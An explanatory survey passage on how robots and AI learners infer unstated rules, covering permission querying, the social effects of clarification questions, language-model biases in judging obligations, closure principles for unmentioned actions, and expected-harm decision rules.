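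Pepper asked about actions at random, even when the answer would make no difference to what it did next. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, choose questions based on the learner's plans. Their robot has a task and knows that it may change some things along the way, such as its own position, and must not change others. It has to ask about everything else, such as whether it may dirty a carpet, and until it gets an answer it assumes that it may not.

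Suppose a robot has to deliver trays to the canteen. The delivery earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The robot knows it may use the corridor, which is now a long detour, and it can ask about three other routes:

| Route | Steps | Worth | Does the robot know it may go this way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Laboratory | 2 | 8 | No |
| Loading bay | 5 | 5 | No |
| Roof | 12 | −2 | No |

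The robot first works out which questions could change its plan. If everything were allowed, it would use the laboratory. If the laboratory were forbidden, it would use the loading bay, and if that were forbidden too, it would use the corridor. It would never choose the roof, so it has no reason to ask about it.

Now suppose the robot can ask only one question. For each question, it considers how much it could lose compared with having asked the other one:

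- **If it asks about the laboratory**, the worst case is that the laboratory is forbidden and the loading bay is allowed. The robot takes the corridor for 2 points when it could have earned 5, so it loses 3.
- **If it asks about the loading bay**, the worst case is that the loading bay is forbidden and the laboratory is allowed. The robot earns 2 points when it could have earned 8, so it loses 6.

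It therefore asks about the laboratory. This is called a minimax-regret choice, because it minimizes the largest possible loss.

The calculation leaves out how likely each answer is. If, after ten walks, the robot estimates a 95 percent chance that the laboratory is banned, asking about it gains only 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points on average. If there is a 50 percent chance that the loading bay is allowed, asking about that gains 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. A robot designed to maximize its average gain should then ask about the loading bay.

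Some questions are useful only together. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a robot could reach a switch by moving a box and then opening a door. Permission to move the box doesn't help if the robot isn't allowed to open the door, so it should ask about the box only if opening the door might be allowed.

The researchers tested their method in 1,500 simulated trials on a small grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot could ask about a fixed number of carpets before it set off. The method always found a minimax-regret set of questions, much faster than checking every combination of relevant carpets. A simpler method that chose questions greedily was often just as good when the robot could ask very few. Random questions did well when the robot could ask about nearly every carpet. The new method's advantage was largest in between, for example with four questions and ten relevant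 carpets.

The robot in these trials already had a safe route and was looking for a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that has no known safe plan. It must find one, or establish that none exists, by asking as few questions as possible.

For example, suppose two routes to a storeroom both go through a gate. One then crosses a carpet and the other requires moving a box. There is a 50 percent chance that the robot is allowed to open the gate, and a 60 percent chance each that it is allowed to walk on the carpet and to move the box. Starting with the gate takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. Starting with the carpet takes 2.24, even though a "yes" is more likely.

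Both methods assume that the user answers correctly and thinks about the environment in the same terms as the robot. In the main versions, the robot learns nothing about the other carpets from an answer about one. Neither method could use an answer like "Yes, but take your boots off" without a more detailed list of possible questions.

### What asking costs

The number of questions grows quickly. Settling whether each of Pepper's six actions is obligatory, optional or forbidden in each of five kinds of place could take 60 questions, even if the rules are the same in every kitchen. Choosing questions by their effect on the plan reduces this number, but leaves the learner knowing little about actions it may need later.

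People may also describe a rule that differs from what they do. A manager might say that nobody may cross the laboratory, although staff cross it every day and nobody objects. The manager may be describing an official rule that people ignore, or one that no longer exists. A learner that combined the manager's answer and the crossings into a single number could no longer tell that they conflict. It would do better to store them separately, as Olson and Forbus's system does, and ask what happens to people who cross.

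A question can also affect the person who hears it. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) were concerned about robots that ask for clarification before checking whether a request is acceptable. If someone tells a robot to hit a student and the robot asks, "Which one?", it seems willing to hit at least one student.

In an online experiment, 58 people watched videos of a Pepper robot. In one video, a man asks it to knock over a computer, and the robot asks whether he means the one on the left or the one on the right. In the other, he asks it to inspect a computer, and it asks the same question. Before and after watching, participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer. The ratings rose by about one standard deviation more among people who saw the first video. The data were about 310 times as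 likely if the videos had different effects as if they didn't. Participants also became more likely to think that the robot itself considered the action permissible.

Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the change might have been caused by the man's request, which also differed between the videos. Participants may have thought that someone in a laboratory wouldn't ask a robot to knock over a computer without a good reason. The study measured only what people said immediately afterward, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts or influences how they act.

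A follow-up, *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020), used two videos in which a man asks the robot Pepper to steal a cash box. In one, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it replies that it cannot steal either because stealing is forbidden. The 80 participants considered the theft less permissible after hearing the refusal than after hearing the question. The data were about 19 times as likely if there was a difference in this direction as if there was none. Because the man makes the same request in both videos, the request alone can't explain this result. But the study had no video in which the robot said nothing, so the question may have weakened the norm or the refusal may have strengthened it.

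The refusal came from a method that Jackson and Williams propose as a solution. When a request is ambiguous, the robot first simulates each possible meaning and checks whether it could carry it out without doing anything forbidden. What it does next depends on how many acceptable meanings it finds:

- **None:** it explains why it can't do any of them.
- **One:** it assumes that the person meant this one, says so and starts. For example, if it may not move a fragile vase, it takes "Get the vase" to mean the plastic one.
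- **Several:** it asks which of these the person meant, and leaves out the rest.

This works only if the robot already knows what is forbidden, and a learner asks because it doesn't. But both studies tested "Which one?", which suggests that the robot is ready to act. "Am I allowed to knock over a computer?" leaves open whether the robot will do it, and might even remind people that there is a norm. Jackson and Williams planned to test questions that draw attention to the norm, such as "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" Until someone compares questions like these with "Which one?", the two studies' results are a good reason for a learner to ask whether it may do something before asking how, but not a reason to stop asking.

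### Asking a language model

A learner could spare people many questions by asking a language model instead. The model's answers can draw on much of what has been written about how people behave in laboratories, but they can't account for the rules of a particular building unless someone supplies them. The answers are therefore most useful as starting estimates, which the learner can revise after watching or asking people who work there.

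One source of training data for such judgments is *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 155,000 norms. Annotators received a setting and a behavior, such as drinking coffee in a cafe, and described situations in which the behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, a customer may drink coffee there, but a barista who is working may not. The collection is therefore good for showing how a norm depends on people's roles and circumstances.

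However, its "expected" label covers both required and very likely behavior, and its "unexpected" label covers both forbidden and unlikely behavior. Ziems and colleagues did this on purpose because they wanted to describe social life rather than judge it. As a result, "unexpected" would be a correct label for crossing the laboratory whether crossing was banned or the laboratory just smelled bad.

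The best of three small language models trained to predict the labels matched the annotators' choices 75.4 percent of the time. But when evaluators checked a sample of the situations, they judged only 55 percent to be correctly labeled. Some of these disagreements reflect what people know. The annotators all lived in the United States, and one marked honoring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at their New Year, while another, who didn't know the tradition, marked it as unexpected.

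Larger models can instead rely too much on particular words. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) gave models sentences about duties and sentences about everyday situations that involve no obligation. They then added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" and asked whether each sentence was deontic, meaning it expressed an obligation. The table shows how often the models answered yes.

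| Model | Duties, without the added words | Duties, with them | Everyday situations, without them | Everyday situations, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 99% | 4% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 93% | 1% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Gemma 9B | 90% | 100% | 1% | 89% |
| Qwen 7B | 39% | 97% | 2% | 88% |

GPT-4o missed nearly all the duties when the sentence had no such word, and found an obligation in nearly every everyday situation when it had one. The wording also influenced people, but much less. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding the words raised people's average rating of everyday situations from 1.9 to 3.3, and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9.

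Part of the effect may come from how the question is worded. "You should take an umbrella when it rains" is worded like an obligation even if nobody has a duty to take one, so a model could reasonably call it deontic. But Park and colleagues report that the bias stayed consistent when they asked instead whether the sentence was an obligation or required compliance in all cases. They also report that worked examples with reasoning reduce the bias. The models in the table all date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

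Models also use words such as "must", "should" and "need to" less often than people do when giving advice. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) compared eleven models with human advice-givers in two settings. People used these words about 48 times per 10,000 words in one setting and 51 in the other, while the models used them between 13 and 34 times. A learner that searches for such words to find obligations, as Olson and Forbus's system does, might therefore miss some of the obligations in a model's answer. It would be safer to ask the model to choose between "obligatory", "optional" and "forbidden", and to repeat the question in different words.

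A learner could also give a model the rules and ask it to apply them, but applying them can be difficult even when the model has all the information it needs. *DeonticBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out what statutes and policies require, forbid or allow in particular cases. All eleven models tested struggled with the hardest problems.

Mistakes can also occur with much simpler rules. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Wason selection task, a classic puzzle about choosing which cases to check for a violation of a rule. In one example, the rule is that a guard must unlock a door if it is sunny. The four cards read "sunny", "rainy", "guard unlocking the door" and "guard leaving". Each shows either the weather or the guard's action, with the other on the back. The correct choices are "sunny", since the guard may have left the door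 locked, and "guard leaving", since it may have been sunny.

Only three of nine models chose these two cards. Another three chose "sunny" and "guard unlocking the door", although a guard who unlocks the door can't have broken the rule, whatever the weather. The example illustrates a typical error, so it doesn't show how often models get such puzzles wrong. But a learner that asked one of these models to find violations in its demonstrations could check people who had done their duty and overlook those who hadn't.

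## What should a learner assume about actions nobody showed or mentioned?

A robot that delivers trays to the canteen will eventually come across something that no demonstration included and no known rule mentions, such as a new covered walkway. It could ask about the walkway, but it still has to decide what to do until someone answers. A closure principle is a default for such cases. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, describe two:

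- **Natural liberty:** any action that isn't explicitly forbidden is permitted.
- **Residual prohibition:** any action that isn't explicitly permitted is forbidden.

Under natural liberty, a child who hears "You can't play in the living room" may play in the kitchen, because no rule forbids it. Under residual prohibition, a child who hears "You can play in the living room" has to stay out of the kitchen, because no rule allows it. A learner can therefore rely on weak permission (the absence of a prohibition) under natural liberty, but needs strong permission (a rule that allows the action) under residual prohibition.

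The robot can stay undecided about whether the walkway is permitted, but it will either use the walkway or not. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, contrast this kind of problem with that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that can't choose between two piles of hay. The donkey can sensibly pick either pile because it knows both are better than starving. Someone who wants to follow a set of rules can't solve the problem this way when the rules don't cover the options, because nothing indicates which option conforms.

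A learner that always goes ahead with actions nobody showed or mentioned follows natural liberty, and one that always holds back follows residual prohibition. If it goes ahead with some of these actions and not others, it follows a mixture, even if it decides by tossing a coin. Its behavior amounts to one of these defaults even if it has no belief about the walkway.

Many learning methods have a built-in default. Strict imitation amounts to residual prohibition, because the imitator does only what it has seen. Lindner and colleagues' learner, which chooses only from mixtures of safe demonstrations, is almost as strict. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm produces a list of constraints, and an agent that obeys only those constraints follows natural liberty. Zhang and colleagues' robot treats any change it is unsure about as forbidden until someone says otherwise.

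Both principles cause trouble if a learner applies them without limits. Suppose that staying off the walkway also counts as an action and that no rule explicitly permits it. Residual prohibition then forbids both using the walkway and staying off it, so it needs an exception for doing nothing. Natural liberty avoids this particular problem because it lets the robot skip anything no rule requires.

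A strict imitator also needs to know which details matter, and the principle of copying only what was demonstrated doesn't settle that. If the imitator had to match every detail, it could never move, because no demonstration would share the exact time, weather and tray colour. But if it describes every demonstration as "walking to the canteen", then crossing the laboratory to get there counts as demonstrated, even if nobody has done it.

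Natural liberty can fail when a group has unwritten rules. Gaus and Nichols give the example of a 1981 cricket match in which New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie with Australia. The Australian captain told his brother to roll the ball along the ground, which made it impossible to hit a six. Officials held that the rules permitted this, but the delivery broke an unwritten rule, and the furor eventually involved the Australian prime minister.

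### What people infer from a few rules

Whether people assume an unmentioned action is allowed can depend on whether they have learned prohibitions or permissions. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, taught people a few rules and then asked about actions the rules didn't cover. In one study, the rules were about which barns the mice on a farm could visit. People who learned that the red and yellow barns were forbidden inferred that the mice could visit the green one, while people who learned that the red and yellow barns were permitted inferred that the mice could not visit the green one.

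Participants who learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to infer natural liberty, though less strongly when an action could cause harm.

The same two philosophers' earlier experiments suggest that the inference from permissions is less dependable. In two studies, with 114 and 49 participants, people who had learned prohibitions favored natural liberty more than chance would predict, while the answers of people who had learned permissions didn't differ significantly from chance. In a later study with 93 participants, the permission group's answers differed strongly from those of the prohibition group and those of a group that had learned both kinds of rule. The latter two groups differed only slightly from each other.

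Stegall and colleagues repeated the barn study and added obligations. They told 120 adults about a farm with four barns and a rulebook with only two rules, about the red and yellow barns. Depending on the group, the rules permitted, prohibited or required visits. The adults then rated from 1 to 6 how permissible, forbidden and obligatory it was for a mouse called Marky to visit the green barn. The researchers also told a simpler version to 103 children aged 4 to 6 and asked whether it was okay for Marky to go into the green barn and whether he had to.

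| What the two rules say | Adults: permissible | Adults: forbidden | Adults: obligatory | Children who said "okay" | Children who said he "has to" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice may visit | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 | 11 of 34 | 9 of 34 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 | 25 of 35 | 13 of 35 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 | 10 of 33 | 7 of 33 |

The adults' answers for permissions and prohibitions fit the earlier findings. Children's answers were similar overall, although their tendency to infer a ban from permissions narrowly missed statistical significance.

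After learning obligations, adults leaned toward permitting a visit to the green barn, while 23 of 33 children said it was not okay. Stegall and colleagues suggest that adults think people who have met their obligations are free to do other things. Young children may be less permissive because they tend to enforce norms strictly, or because they confuse what one ought to do with what one can do. The researchers add that adults in cultures with stricter norms might answer more like the children.

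The adults' average of 4.02 wasn't significantly above the midpoint of 3.5, although they rated the visit as significantly less forbidden than the midpoint. The adults also disagreed a lot. The standard deviation was 2.27, close to the largest possible for that average, so most of them must have chosen ratings near one end of the scale or the other. If everyone had chosen 1 or 6, about 60 percent would have called the visit permissible and 40 percent impermissible. Many adults therefore seem to have made the same inference as most of the children.

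The researchers were still testing children when they published these results. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), which appears to report the completed study, covers 115 adults and 120 children. It finds that, unlike adults, children who learned prohibitions remained restrictive about new actions until age 5.

Neither adults nor children generally inferred a new obligation from any of the rules. Adults rated obligation higher after learning prohibitions than after learning permissions, but both averages were well below the midpoint. Stegall and colleagues doubt that people have to learn every obligation explicitly, because earlier research found that young children think people are obliged to help even strangers, but learning two rules about barns was apparently not enough for participants to infer a new one.

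### Why a teacher's silence matters

Nichols and Gaus had predicted their main results by assuming that people expect a teacher to choose informative examples. Suppose a teacher is listing forbidden barns and remembers to mention each one 95 percent of the time. The teacher would have a 5 percent chance of leaving out the green barn if it were forbidden, and would certainly leave it out if it were permitted. So if the teacher doesn't mention the green barn, the odds that it is forbidden fall by a factor of 20.

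If an equally thorough teacher lists permitted barns instead, silence about a barn multiplies the odds of a ban by 20. A learner that starts at even odds would then consider a ban about 95 percent likely, compared with about 5 percent in the other case.

Some of Gaus and Nichols's participants explained their answers this way. One wrote that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that."

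The same reasoning doesn't explain why people favor liberty after learning one rule of each kind. If the teacher mentions 95 percent of prohibitions and 95 percent of permissions, silence is equally likely whether an action is prohibited or permitted, so it doesn't change the odds of a ban. People may assume from the start that most actions are permitted, or they may expect teachers to mention permissions less often than prohibitions. If a teacher mentions 95 percent of prohibitions but only half of permissions, silence divides the odds of a ban by 10.

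In the adult version of the barn study, participants also knew that the rulebook contained only two rules. When both were permissions, neither rule forbade the green barn, but people still thought it was off limits. This makes sense if they assumed that the permissions had a purpose, since there would be little point in permitting visits to the red and yellow barns if mice could go anywhere.

### Teaching and merely acting

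Demonstrations by people who follow the rules resemble a list of permitted actions. A learner that treats them as examples chosen by a helpful teacher would therefore infer residual prohibition, the principle that any action not shown to be permitted is forbidden. This inference assumes that the demonstrators meant to teach, but people usually don't choose their route to lunch, for example, to inform anyone.

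Who chose the examples matters to human learners. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* describes a word-learning experiment in which people tended to generalize differently from the same examples depending on whether they came from a knowledgeable person or a naive one.

Milli and Dragan's *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) applies this to robots. In their example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches one person, who walks on the pavement. If the grass is permitted, someone just going somewhere is equally likely to walk on either, while a perfect teacher would always walk on the grass to show it is allowed.

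Real teachers may be less consistent. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) models a teacher who considers what a learner would conclude from each possible demonstration. The teacher chooses a demonstration with probability proportional to P^α, where P is the probability the learner would then assign to the correct answer, and α is how strongly the teacher favors informative demonstrations.

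In the grass example, suppose the learner starts at even odds that the grass is permitted and assumes the person is merely acting. After seeing someone on the grass, the learner is certain that it is permitted, so P is 1. After seeing someone on the pavement, P is 1/3. With α at 1, a teacher who knows that the grass is permitted would walk on it with probability 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75 percent.

| Who is walking | Chance of using the pavement if grass is permitted | Effect of a pavement walk on the odds of a ban |
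|---|---|---|
| Someone merely acting | 50% | × 2 |
| A teacher with α = 1 | 25% | × 4 |
| A teacher with α = 2 | 10% | × 10 |
| A perfect teacher | 0% | A ban is certain |

A robot that mistakes an ordinary walker for a perfect teacher will treat a ban as certain after seeing one walk on the pavement. If it started at even odds, it will be wrong in a third of such cases. If it instead gives the walker a 50 percent chance of being a perfect teacher, the walk multiplies the odds of a ban by 4, and later evidence can still reverse the conclusion.

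Ho and colleagues tested whether people demonstrate differently when they are teaching. In one experiment, 59 participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some only had to reach the goal, and others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people approached from a direction that made their destination clearer. On a scale from 0 to 3, the teachers averaged 1.82 and the others 1.05.

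The other experiment is closer to the problem of unmentioned actions. The grid contained orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each color was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. White tiles were always safe. The 58 participants knew which colors were safe. Those who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were teaching walked over several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth between safe colors.

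If a teacher goes out of their way to visit every safe color, a learner has good reason to think the remaining colors are dangerous. But when someone just takes the shortest route, the colors they skip may only be ones that are not on it. The experiment used costs rather than rules, so it doesn't show whether people would demonstrate permissions the same way.

People don't always change their behavior to teach, either. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), participants taught others about a game in which they collected objects with different values. Most who taught by demonstration played for the highest score, and their scores didn't differ significantly from those of people playing alone. In rounds where the teachers played less well, the researchers found no clear teaching strategy, such as picking up a single object to show its value.

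A robot that doesn't know whether someone is teaching has to risk one of two mistakes. Milli and Dragan prove that treating an ordinary walker as a teacher can't turn out better than treating a teacher as an ordinary walker. They call a robot "literal" if it assumes that people are merely acting and "pedagogic" if it assumes that they are teaching. The proof compares how well each robot does:

1. The literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone merely acting, because the teacher chooses demonstrations that help it.
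2. With someone merely acting, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because it makes the right assumption.
3. The literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as the pedagogic robot with someone merely acting.

The proof assumes that a teacher's demonstrations are at least as useful to the literal robot as ordinary behavior, which may not hold for real people. Milli and Dragan therefore used data from the colored-tile experiment to test how often each robot identified the safe colors. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse when people were merely acting than the literal robot did when people were teaching. Even when people were teaching, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly.

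They think this is probably because people vary in how much they teach, which hurts the pedagogic robot more. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching didn't help. A robot should therefore be cautious about inferring a ban from what someone leaves out, unless it has good evidence that the person is choosing demonstrations to inform it.

Young children sometimes copy or enforce what they see even when nobody appears to be teaching. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* describes conflicting findings. In one study, 14-month-olds were more likely to copy an inefficient action when the adult communicated with them than when they happened to see it. In another, 5-year-olds copied unnecessary actions whether or not the adult communicated with them.

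Some children also protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult they saw only once. They may have inferred a rule, but *Rethinking Norm Psychology* considers it more likely that the unfamiliar action upsets them and that they have learned that words like "no" and "must" change others' behavior. If so, their protests don't show that they took everything the adult left out to be forbidden.

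### Weighing the risk of a ban

A learner doesn't have to use the same default for every action. It can estimate the probability p that an action is forbidden, the harm H of breaking the ban and the benefit B of acting compared with its best permitted alternative. If it wants to maximize the average result, it should act when

p × H < B.

Suppose the corridor takes eight steps and is worth 2 points, while the covered walkway takes four steps and is worth 6. The walkway is then worth 4 points more. If breaking a ban would do 50 points of harm, the robot should use the walkway only if the probability of a ban is below 4/50, or 8 percent. If the harm would be only 5 points, the limit rises to 80 percent.

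The same rule applies when demonstrations provide some evidence. In an earlier example, ten walks raised the probability of a ban on crossing the laboratory from 1 percent to about 37 percent. If crossing the laboratory saves the robot six steps, it is worth the risk only when breaking a ban would do less than about 16 points of harm.

To compare this rule with the two closure principles, suppose a robot encounters 100 unmentioned actions, each with a benefit of 1 point. Most are minor, such as putting a tray down on an empty table, but five are dangerous, such as opening a gas valve.

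| | 95 minor actions | 5 dangerous actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each is forbidden | 5% | 20% | |
| Harm of breaking each ban | 4 | 1,000 | |
| Average result of natural liberty | +76 | −995 | −919 |
| Average result of residual prohibition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average result of the decision rule | +76 | 0 | +76 |

Natural liberty does worst here because of a few dangerous actions. Without them, it would do as well as the decision rule, and residual prohibition would give up 76 points with no benefit in return. With accurate estimates, the decision rule can't do worse on average than either principle, because it considers each action separately.

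The estimates matter most for dangerous actions. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 1,000, the robot should act only if the probability of a ban is below 0.1 percent. A few demonstrations that don't include the action can't establish that, so the robot should usually avoid it unless someone explicitly permits it. When little harm is possible, a rough estimate may be enough to justify going ahead.

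This fits Nichols and Gaus's finding that people are less inclined to infer natural liberty when an action could cause harm. A harmful action is more likely to be forbidden, and breaking that ban would also do more damage. But their participants were judging what was permitted, and may not have weighed benefits and harms.

The rule can't be used with a hard constraint, which no benefit justifies breaking. The harm of breaking it would be infinite, so even a one-in-a-billion chance that an action is banned would stop the robot from taking it. A robot with hard constraints needs a different limit, such as never doing anything that has more than a 1 percent chance of being forbidden. With that limit, it will still sometimes break a real ban.

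A single decision can also leave out the value of learning. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the walkway is forbidden and breaking the ban would do 50 points of harm. The expected harm of one trip is 10 points and the benefit is 4, so the robot should stay off the walkway. But if it has 100 deliveries to make and people's reactions to the first trip would reveal the rule, trying the walkway is worth about 311 points on average:

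- If the walkway is permitted, the robot gains 4 points on each of 100 trips. This contributes 0.8 × 400 = 320 points.
- If it is forbidden, the robot gains 4 points, does 50 points of harm and then stops. This contributes 0.2 × (−46), or about −9 points.

If the harm were 5,000 points instead, trying the walkway would lose about 679 points on average. Asking could provide the same information without this risk.

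A robot that always follows residual prohibition never makes the first trip, so it can't learn from people's reactions that the walkway is permitted. Gaus and Nichols make a similar argument about whole societies. They think moral systems based on natural liberty have an advantage in open, changing societies because these systems let people explore new circumstances. They also discuss an objection from the philosophers Rainer Forst and Stephen Macedo, who worry that starting from natural liberty exempts liberty from justification and favors it over equality or justice. The robot's calculation has a related weakness, because it adds up benefits and harms even when the owner gets the benefits and someone else suffers the harm.

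A simpler way to combine the two principles is to set a boundary, with natural liberty inside it and residual prohibition outside. For example, the canteen manager might tell the robot that it may use any route on the ground floor unless a sign forbids it, but must not go anywhere else without permission. If the new walkway is on the ground floor, the robot can then try it without separate permission. But if the walkway leads out of the building and back in, the robot first has to work out whether the manager meant "the ground floor" to include it.
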